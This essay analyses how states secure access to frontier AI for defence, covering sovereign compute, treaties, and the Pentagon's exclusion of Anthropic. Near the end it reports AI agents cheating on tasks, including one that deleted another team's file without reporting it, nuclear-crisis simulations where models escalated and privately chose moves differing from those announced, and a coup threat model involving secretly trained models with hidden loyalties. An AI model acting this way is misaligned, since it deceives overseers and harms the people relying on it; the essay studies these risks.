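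Hurel expects the rules to fragment because each lab and each government sets its own terms. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models under a published law, while the United States uses a classified threshold to decide which models its agencies should see early. She also expects excluded countries to build their own models or turn to Chinese open-weight ones. She fears that labs will shape their products to please Washington, because early government access and "trusted partner" status can help them win business, and because a lab that negotiates alone has little power to refuse.

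Hurel proposes a shared, published standard for who gets access, when and for what purpose. This would help allies plan, but it would not guarantee them access, because Washington could publish criteria that Britain fails to meet. Agreeing on standards also takes longer than a dangerous flaw takes to spread. Hurel concedes this and suggests starting with basic rules on disclosure.

### Treating access as a strategic dependency

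Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to the best AI models becomes part of a country's security, because cyber defenders who can't use them fall behind attackers who do. They compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

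Under one proposal, governments would enter the loss of access to a foreign model in their national risk registers, and operators of power grids and similar systems would include it in their continuity plans. Each organisation would have two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. This advice is hard for a NATO defence ministry to follow in full, because the only two producing countries are the United States and China. The ministry would probably have to settle for two American labs, and one order from Washington could stop both from supplying it.

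This is why Woodward and Rogoyski emphasize diplomacy so heavily. They want dependent states to negotiate published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. They also recommend a modest national computing estate to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure. This would be a sovereign capability, meaning one that a state can operate without the continuing permission of another state or a company.

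They estimate that such an estate would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a rough calculation supports this. By their figures, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, its large open-weight model, so one installation would cost about $2 million to $3 million. Fifty would cost roughly $100 million to $160 million and draw about 5 megawatts, the same as Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer.

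Whether 50 would be enough depends on the work, because AI agents that spend hours on a task use far more computing than staff who ask an occasional question. The chips also need replacing every few years, and testing models and training people to run them would add tens of millions of dollars a year. Britain can still afford this, since it has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030.

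Putting data centres in Britain does not guarantee that Britain can keep using them. Foreign cloud providers own and operate most of the computing on British soil, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. If an American company controls the software that manages a data centre in Wales, an American order could shut the data centre down.

The June order lasted less than three weeks, so it might prove to be a one-off, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it. Later events support both views. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). By 11 October it had dropped the request, according to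 a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### Own, collaborate or access

The British government introduced the "own, collaborate, access" framework in its 2021 review of security, defence and foreign policy, for deciding how to obtain each important technology. Owning a technology means leading its development and keeping the work at home, from discovery to production. Collaborating means contributing something distinctive to a joint effort, and accessing means acquiring the technology from others through purchases, deals and relationships. A state can choose differently for each part of an AI system, for instance by owning the data centre and buying the chips.

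| Strategy | Place in the British scheme | Capability given up | Options kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| National champion | Own | The gap between its models and the best American ones | Keep running and improving models under national law |
| Open-weight models run at home | Own the operation, access the training | Some months of progress, and more in cyber work | Keep a downloaded version, or move to any newer published one |
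| Guaranteed access by treaty | Access | Little while the treaty lasts, though the price may include concessions elsewhere | Use the best models, with notice before losing them |
| Pooling among allies | Collaborate | Speed, and sole control over use | Afford more computing and bargain as a group |

### A national champion

France comes closest to owning the AI its government uses. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company and Europe's best-known developer of large language models. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, which run on French infrastructure. The United States could not simply switch them off with an order like the one in June, and France can have them adapted to its military's needs.

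France gives up performance in return. If the 50 top-ranked models are all American or Chinese, none is Mistral's. The ministry can still buy American models for work where the difference matters, but it then needs the US government's permission.

A national champion can also leave the state dependent on a single domestic supplier, and the state may have to rescue the company if it runs short of money. French officials would at least be dealing with a firm under French law.

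Britain has no leading AI lab of its own. DeepMind began in London, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns it. British-owned efforts are smaller. The start-up Cosine trained a model called Lumen entirely in Britain on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, according to DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty*. A group of companies that includes the arms maker BAE Systems plans what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model. The term "frontier" looks optimistic, because a leading lab's training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI.

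A state that wants its own model will pay much less to match an older level of capability than to match today's leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took $50 million of computing to train would take about $2 million three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A state can therefore choose how far to trail the leaders, but the cost rises steeply as the gap narrows.

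### Open-weight models at home

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that holding the weights also lets a government control the model on its own terms, but this control covers only the version the government downloaded.

The loss of capability is largest in cyber work. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models, which they ran without some of their safeguards. On a simulated company network that required 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. In another test, of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed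 models did so about 20 times.

These tests measured offensive ability, and much defensive work is easier. Woodward and Rogoyski think a model some way behind the leaders can sort through security logs, review code and decide which flaws to fix first. The gap would matter much more to a ministry that needs to find unknown flaws before an enemy does.

CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* overstates the case when it argues that no country can suddenly ban an open model. In July, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and allied companies that do business in America might have to obey them. A ban could not erase copies a ministry had already stored, however, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights and enough computing power to run them, instead of relying on a hosting service.

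### Access by treaty

A treaty would give an ally the best models at the lowest cost, for as long as the United States kept its word. Britain's current arrangement is much weaker. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the Tech Prosperity Deal as based on an informal memorandum that includes joint AI research and exports of AI models. Talks resumed in February but stalled over Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules. Access to AI is now part of a wider trade negotiation, and Britain might have to give up tax revenue or weaken a domestic law to secure it.

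A firmer deal can require concessions. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, obtained a framework for a huge AI campus by accepting US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

A useful guarantee would have to restrain the American government, which is difficult. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make a lesser agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it. Even a treaty would probably allow exceptions for national security, which was the reason given for the June order. It also would not oblige a lab to sell to a foreign military whose plans it disliked. The most reliable version would deliver each model's weights to a British facility, so that if the promise were broken, Britain would lose the next model but keep the current one. Washington would then have to trust Britain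 to protect the weights from theft.

Britain has lost this kind of access before. It worked with the United States on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the two countries' leaders agreed to keep working together afterwards, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation.

### Pooling among allies

Several allies could share costs that none can afford alone. The EU aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even five would have only about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 at a single American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

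Pooling would work better for running models, testing them and keeping a shared fallback than for training frontier models, which takes far more computing power. Allies that bargained together would also be harder for Washington to ignore, since American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

The partners would have to agree on what the shared model may do. Germany held up British sales of the jointly built Eurofighter to Saudi Arabia for years because it objected to the buyer. A shared military model could lead to similar disputes over targeting or surveillance, and Britain would face several European vetoes instead of an American one. One solution is to share the weights and let each country run its own copy under its own rules.

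### Foreign chips and the value of a fallback

All four strategies rely on foreign chips, and critics ask why a state should pay so much for such limited sovereignty. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in the Center for a New American Security's index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The index concludes that building national data centres mostly shifts dependence from one part of the American supply to another. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* adds that failing to use the best systems also threatens sovereignty, and advises leaders to secure access instead of trying to own every model and data centre.

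The new American chip rules strengthen this objection. The November regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because of the risk that they will end up in China. Chips for American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian company that wants to build a national data centre therefore depends on a licence that an American competitor in the same city does not need.

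But losing the supply of chips does harm more slowly than losing a service. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 the day the order arrived. A country that stopped receiving new chips could keep using its existing ones for several years while it looked for another source or negotiated.

A weaker home model is most useful when a country loses access to a stronger American one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the American model is worth 100 a year to a ministry and the home model is worth 60. If the ministry loses the American model for 19 days every year, the fallback is worth 60 × 19/365, or about 3 a year. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance each year of losing the American model for the whole year, the fallback's expected value is also 3 a year (0.05 × 60). On these figures, the ministry should not pay 10 a year for a fallback.

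The answer changes if a cut-off is likely to come at the worst time. If the models were worth five times as much during a war, and the ministry expected to lose access then, the fallback would be worth 15 a year. In June 2026 it would have been worth less than 3, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models. The case for paying for a fallback therefore depends on the risk of a much wider cut-off than the one in June 2026.

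A fallback may also help a country get better access. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to resume sharing nuclear weapons information with it. Britain's own programme was one reason, because it left Britain with less to learn and more to offer. An AI model loses its value much faster than a bomb design, so a country that wanted the same leverage in AI would have to keep paying for new models.

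## The case for keeping leading labs in defence systems

Most democracies would like to have a leading AI lab under their own laws. The United States has several, and in 2026 it excluded one from its military systems. The argument for keeping such labs in defence systems has six premises. Few people hold all six, and the premises support different policies, from buying a lab's models to forcing the lab to supply them.

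### 1. Frontier models give a real military advantage

The Pentagon and Anthropic both want AI used in defence. The Pentagon's January strategy called for an "AI-first warfighting force" (Fattahi, 2026, *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*).

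The best evidence concerns cyber operations. In the government tests of July 2026, the strongest closed models took over a simulated company network far more often than the open-weight Kimi K3 did. A simulated network is easier to take over than a real one with alert defenders, and no public record shows what these models have achieved in an actual operation.

The National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model within weeks of the Pentagon's designation. The agency had no existing Mythos workflows to protect, so it presumably wanted the model for its capabilities, whereas the military may have kept using Claude because it was difficult to remove. Price may also have been a factor, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic did some of its Mythos security work at no cost to national security customers.

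The evidence on intelligence analysis is weaker. The Army's Maven exercises tested the whole system, not just the language model. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Fattahi notes that the extent of its role is disputed. In April, Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported that Claude was being used in the war with Iran. Neither report measures how much the model helped.

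Most other claims come from people with a product to sell or a decision to defend. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Emil Michael, who ran the Pentagon's move to other suppliers, said the move had "been great". An official with less at stake told Vincent that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey".

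The best objection, from Sanders and Schneier, is that the leading models are nearly interchangeable. They say users prefer one provider's best model to the second, third or even tenth best only about six times in ten. If so, a military would lose little by shutting out any one lab.

But that figure describes users in general, many of whom ask questions that any good model can answer. The July tests found much larger differences between models on hard cyber tasks, although they compared closed models with an open-weight one. The gap between two leading American labs is probably smaller. The premise is therefore well supported for cyber work. For analysis, the evidence supports having a good model, but not necessarily the best one.

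### 2. Rivals will use theirs

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to make civilian companies, universities and research serve the armed forces. Fattahi argues that it "faces no equivalent corporate resistance", so China can put AI into military use faster even where its technology is worse. He adds that China's army has set 2027 as the target for integrated AI-enabled warfare.

The claim about resistance is plausible, but Fattahi gives no evidence for it, and a Chinese company with doubts would be unlikely to air them in public, let alone sue the defence ministry. Even with a willing supplier, the Chinese army still has to connect its data, test the models and train its officers, tasks that have taken the Pentagon years.

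China also has far less computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI in November that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

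The largest American sites are growing faster than that. Epoch AI found that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would have about 3 per cent of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

Chips are the main constraint. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's longer report on Huawei forecasts that Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also forecasts that Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period, which cancels much of Huawei's gain.

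Comparing single sites makes China look weaker than it is, because Chinese companies also rent foreign machines. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the South China Morning Post, puts this remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. The American chip rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict such access, but it is too early to know how well it will work.

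American policy could also narrow the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's huge build-out of electric power could also help it catch up. Cheap power makes inefficient chips easier to run, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips.

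The computing gap matters most for training new models and for running very large numbers of AI agents. An army needs much less computing power to run an existing model. If each copy of Kimi K3 ran on 64 chips about as powerful as H100s, Horinger alone could run more than 1,200 copies. China's best published models are also only about three months behind the American ones on general tasks.

China can therefore use good AI in its armed forces now, whatever happens at Horinger. This is a strong reason for the United States to use good AI too, but a weaker reason to rush the terms, because a rival with so little computing power is unlikely to build a long lead while the Pentagon spends a few months negotiating with a lab or testing its model.

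### 3. A lab shut out is slow to bring back

A lab that already supplies the military can deliver its next model quickly. The January strategy sets a target of having suppliers' models ready for military use within 30 days of public release. A new supplier first needs approval for the classified networks, which takes months.

Suppose a new model leads its rivals for three months. If its maker is already a supplier and meets the 30-day target, the military can use the model for two of those months. If the maker is not already a supplier and approval takes three months, the military gets the model just as its lead ends.

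A company's own policies can also keep it out of defence work. After leaving Project Maven, Google kept a ban on weapons and surveillance work until February 2025, though it still joined the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022.

Exclusion might deter other companies too. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade groups filed in Anthropic's case on 22 April, warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Nine days later the Pentagon announced the first of its agreements with eight companies, so the largest firms were evidently not deterred. Smaller firms may have been, but there is no public record of companies that decide not to bid.

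One objection is that exclusion only suspends the option of using a lab, because the Pentagon could lift Anthropic's designation at any time and the company wants to work with it again. After Anthropic's court victory in August, a spokesperson said the company was still focused on "working productively with the government" on national security, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

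This is largely right, but the option of bringing Claude back gets worse with time. The Pentagon finished removing Claude in early October, over a month late, because the model was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report of a BBC story. Developers have since rebuilt that work around other models. Restoring Claude would mean doing some of the work a third time, and few managers would volunteer while another dispute could bring the designation back.

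The loss from excluding a lab depends on how far ahead that lab gets. Suppose three labs take equal turns in the lead, and the best model is worth 100 to a ministry and the next best 90. A ministry that excludes one lab loses 10 for a third of the time, or about 3 on average. If the excluded lab leads with an ability that the others lack, and the next best model is worth only 40, the average loss is 20. The loss is small in ordinary times but large if the excluded lab has a breakthrough, and nobody knows in advance which lab will have one.

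### 4. Elected governments should decide military use

Hegseth made this argument most bluntly, accusing Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

The argument has force because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for an operation, but neither can remove a supplier's chief executive. A supplier's restriction also binds later governments that did not agree to it. Sanders and Schneier, who are very critical of the administration, accept that the Pentagon is an unusual customer. They point out that tanks and hand grenades do not come with ethical guard rails, and say the department can reasonably demand products that meet its needs.

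They also give the standard reply that a company may decide which terms to offer and the Pentagon may decide whom to buy from. Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made a similar argument at the May hearing, saying that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't suit them. TechNet adds in its brief that the government has relied for decades on buying technology under commercial terms.

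A refusal to sell amounts to a veto only when the buyer has no other supplier. If each of three labs had a 30 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, and they decided independently, all three would refuse less than 3 per cent of the time. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. That was a good reason to change suppliers, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic had a veto.

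The Pentagon's case is stronger when a model is already in use. According to Fattahi, officials said in February that the two restrictions contained "considerable grey area" and that negotiating case by case was "unworkable". Claude then had no approved substitute on the classified networks, so a disagreement about what the contract allowed could have held up an operation. Refusals that a lab trains into its model raise the same problem, and the D.C. Circuit's majority gave them heavy weight.

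Approving a second model resolves most of this worry, since an officer whose request is refused can try the other. It would not help if every lab refused the same request. But if all the leading developers thought a use too dangerous, officials would have good reason to find out why before overruling them.

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic. The legal dispute was about what else the government may do to a company.

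The premise also leaves open which part of the elected government should decide. Sanders and Schneier want Congress to pass new limits if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable. A law would bind every supplier and every administration, and no company would have to enforce limits on its own customer. Until Congress acts, allowing "any lawful use" leaves most of the decision to the department that wants to use the model.

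### 5. Careful labs do more good inside than outside

Amodei thinks democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves, and Anthropic has acted on this belief since 2024. He also wrote in February that in "a narrow set of cases" AI can undermine democratic values instead of defending them. On this view, a lab can help defend democracies and protect their values by supplying the military but refusing those cases. If it refuses to supply the military at all, the military will buy from a company that sets fewer limits.

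The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two restrictions for about two years, which is some evidence that a lab can supply defence systems while keeping such limits. A supplier also learns where its model fails in government work and can then fix the problem or warn other users. Anthropic learned of one such failure from the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Critics call the position self-serving. Sanders and Schneier admire Amodei's stance but consider it "primarily posturing". They argue that a reputation for being the moral supplier is valuable in a market where the products are so similar, and that Anthropic knew what it was agreeing to when it signed with Palantir in 2024 and the Pentagon in 2025. They also say that Amodei's writing on democracy avoids the question of how to work with the present US government.

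In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. Its order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, cited evidence that refusing had benefited the company. Amodei had told employees that the public and the media saw them "as the heroes (we're #2 in the App store now!)", and had said publicly that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected.

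Still, the same order found that Anthropic had documented potentially significant losses. The company's estimate of several billion dollars covered the wider bans as well as the designation, so it doesn't contradict Amodei's public statement. Refusing the government could have gone very badly for the company, which makes pure marketing an unlikely motive. A company can also profit from a restriction that protects people, as food companies do from safety labels.

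A more serious problem is that a lab's influence depends on being hard to replace. Anthropic could insist on its terms while Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, but the Pentagon reacted by finding replacements. Each new supplier reduces what any one lab can demand. To keep its place, a careful lab may then have to give up the restrictions that were its reason for taking part.

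Labs can also have influence from outside. Anthropic's lawsuits put emails, test procedures and contract terms on the public record. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. None of this put the restrictions back into Pentagon contracts. So far, it seems that a careful lab can do useful work inside defence systems while officials tolerate its restrictions, but has little power to make officials accept them.

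### 6. Defence ties protect labs against theft and sabotage

AI labs are targets for theft of their model weights and sabotage of their data centres. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that commercial companies cannot defend themselves alone against a determined state. Arnold, a political scientist, relies heavily on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. The report also described how hackers could work out a small model's design from its hardware's power use alone.

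Arnold would set requirements according to how dangerous a model is. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose safety tests and keep their weights secret. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres, staff with federal clearances and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. He describes the spending on these protections as a joint investment by the government and the labs.

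Defence work can help with some of this. Staff with clearances can receive secret warnings about who is trying to break in, and a company that has passed vetting for secret work has probably improved its procedures in the process.

A spy would want Claude's weights whether or not the Pentagon used Claude, and Arnold's tiers depend on what a model can do, not on who uses it. A facility clearance mainly protects government secrets held by the company, and doesn't require guards at the commercial data centre where the company trains its next model. Supplying the military may even add to the risk, by creating extra copies of the weights and making the lab a more attractive target for enemy intelligence services.

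Governments may share warnings and pay for security more readily when a lab is also a supplier. That is a reason to provide this help separately from supply contracts, so that a contract dispute cannot end it. Arnold gives the example of a bill that would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook for AI developers. The agency could also give that advice to a lab excluded from defence systems.

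Under his strictest tier, a lab's models and methods would be state secrets, so the lab would struggle to sell to ordinary customers, whose money pays for its research. It might then need much more government funding, which would make it more dependent on the government.

### What the premises support

A ministry can keep a lab available without buying heavily from it. It could maintain the lab's clearance, test each new model on the ministry's own tasks and give the lab a small contract for uses both sides accept. Compulsion goes much further, because it forces the lab to supply the model on terms the lab has refused.

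| Premise | Buying from leading labs | Keeping them available | Compelling them to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Yes, most clearly for cyber work | Yes | Only if no willing lab can do the job |
| Rivals will use AI | Yes, though any good model may do | Yes | Only in an emergency |
| Slow return | A small contract is enough | Yes, this is the main reason | No |
| Elected control | Only on terms that officials accept | No, it also permits exclusion | Yes, if the law allows it |
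| Influence from inside | Yes, while the lab keeps some of its terms | Partly | No, a compelled lab has lost its say |
| Protection from theft | No | Partly, through clearances and shared warnings | Supports compulsory security, not supply |

The argument for elected control is the only one that directly supports overriding a lab's refusal, and even that isn't enough alone. The government would also need a task important enough to justify compelling the lab and no other supplier able to do it. These conditions could all hold in a major war, but it wasn't clear that they did in February 2026, when Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from.

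The case changes again if a different model takes the lead every few months. Michael told reporters that the industry's leader changes "every month", or perhaps every week. Sanders and Schneier likewise say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google overtake each other every few months.

If the lead passes often between labs, military advantage is a reason to have access to several labs, but not to keep any particular one for its current model, since another lab will soon have a better one. The time it takes to bring back an excluded lab also matters more, because a ministry that waits until a lab leads before approving it will usually be too late. But the ministry loses little by not having a lab's model while it leads, unless that lab has something the others lack.

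If a lab's lead lasts only three months, the argument for influence from inside weakens most, because the lab has little time to bargain before officials can threaten to use someone else's model. The security argument weakens in part, because stolen weights soon fall behind, although stolen training methods would stay useful for longer. The argument for elected control still holds in principle, but any one company's refusal matters less when officials can buy a comparable model elsewhere.

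There is almost no case left for compelling a lab to supply a model. Anthropic's lawsuit in California took more than five months to reach judgment, and the company released Claude Fable 5 during that time. If a government spent as long in court over an order for one model, it could win and receive a model that rivals had already overtaken. It would then need the lab's cooperation to get the next one.

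## The case against keeping leading labs in defence systems

A government that gets a capable model for its armed forces may also be able to use it against its own citizens. That worry drives much of the opposition to keeping leading labs in defence systems. Other critics doubt that the models are reliable enough for war, or think that military work changes the labs for the worse.

### Power without willing people

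*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove an old check on power. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent tanks to surround the Russian parliament, but an elite unit would not storm the building and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would no longer need their consent.

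The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a lab could secretly train a model to serve them while it appears to work normally for everyone else. Or a small group could get much better models than anyone else has, and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

The same reasoning applies to abuses much smaller than a coup. Suppose each person working on an illegal surveillance programme has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. With 1,000 staff, someone will almost certainly expose it. If AI does most of the work and only 20 staff remain, the programme has about an 82 per cent chance of staying secret.

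This is a reason to keep labs out of defence only if AI can replace most of the people who might refuse and the government cannot get similar AI elsewhere. The first condition does not yet hold for soldiers, because a language model cannot do physical work such as guarding a bridge. It is closer to holding for surveillance, which is mostly desk work. The second condition looks doubtful. About two months after the ban on Claude, eight other companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon, though it is unclear how well their models replace it. If the careful labs left, a government that wanted obedient AI could buy it from the others.

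Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want labs and governments to agree that models will refuse to help with a coup, outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and governments to buy from several suppliers. They do not ask labs to stay out of defence, so their argument supports conditions on military work more than withdrawal.

### What "lawful" allows

An "any lawful use" clause restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does, and much of American surveillance law is older than the technology. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But agencies can buy location data from brokers, who collect it from phone apps. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought.

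Suppose an agency buys a month of location data for one city, with a number in place of each phone owner's name. It could then have a model do the following:

1. Pick out the 20,000 phones that were at an anti-war protest.
2. Find where each phone spends the night, and match the address to property and voter records to get a name.
3. Find where it spends working hours, which usually reveals the owner's employer.
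4. Add the owner's public posts, and rank everyone by how likely they are to organise another protest.

Under its reading of the law, the agency would not need a warrant for any of these steps. Reviewing all 20,000 people at two hours each would take one analyst 40,000 hours, or about 22 years of full-time work. The model would cost $10,000, assuming 50 cents of computing per person, and might finish in a day. The high cost of labour used to protect people from this kind of review where the law did not.

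A court might still find the finished list illegal, but somebody would have to find out about it before they could sue. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts government records of how people use their free speech rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. A judge could also treat the combined file as a search even if no single purchase was one.

The law on weapons is even looser. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main limit is a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a report that Emil Michael told senators in May that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". The administration had asked to raise the budget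 of the Pentagon's autonomous systems group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year.

A president can change other rules quickly. The privacy group EPIC reports in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the Biden administration had a framework that banned some national security uses of AI and required extra checks on others. In June, NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum on which that framework was based, without setting out a similar one. EPIC also objects that the new text refers to the rights of American "citizens", although the same protections cover many non-citizens living in the country.

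The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Its defenders can add that Anthropic's ban was no clearer than the law, and that the company could not have enforced the ban on a classified network. Congress therefore has good reason to write a better law, but a lab's leaving does not close the gap in the current one.

### Simulated nuclear crises

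In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, lasting 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action, and then privately chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, so a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more violent than the model had chosen.

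In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or began a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident worsened a move that was already extreme. Gemini chose it once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

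GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. A ministry that tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

The headline figure is weaker evidence about war than it sounds. Under Payne's rules, the side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and enough territory won the game. A restrained player was therefore likely to lose, and GPT-5.2 lost all of its open-ended games against other models. The models' instructions also described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and very willing to take risks. No humans played under the same rules, so we can't tell whether they would have done better. Each model played a side only 14 times, so the difference between Claude's 86 per cent and GPT-5.2's 64 per cent could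 easily be chance.

Payne cites an earlier study, from 2024, in which Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive. All of these models are now old. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since tested models on decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, as well as escalation.

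Payne notes that nobody is proposing to let a language model decide on nuclear war. The more likely danger is that a model advising a tired officer gives more violent advice when the officer mentions a deadline. The simulations are a good reason to test for that before using a model in planning, but they provide little evidence about using one to translate documents or find software flaws.

### Agents that cheat

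Cheating matters to more kinds of military work. An AI agent cheats when it makes an unfinished task look finished, or breaks a rule to finish it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, with five runs of each version. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

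The figures for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Does its maker have a Pentagon agreement for classified networks? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | No |
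| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | Yes |
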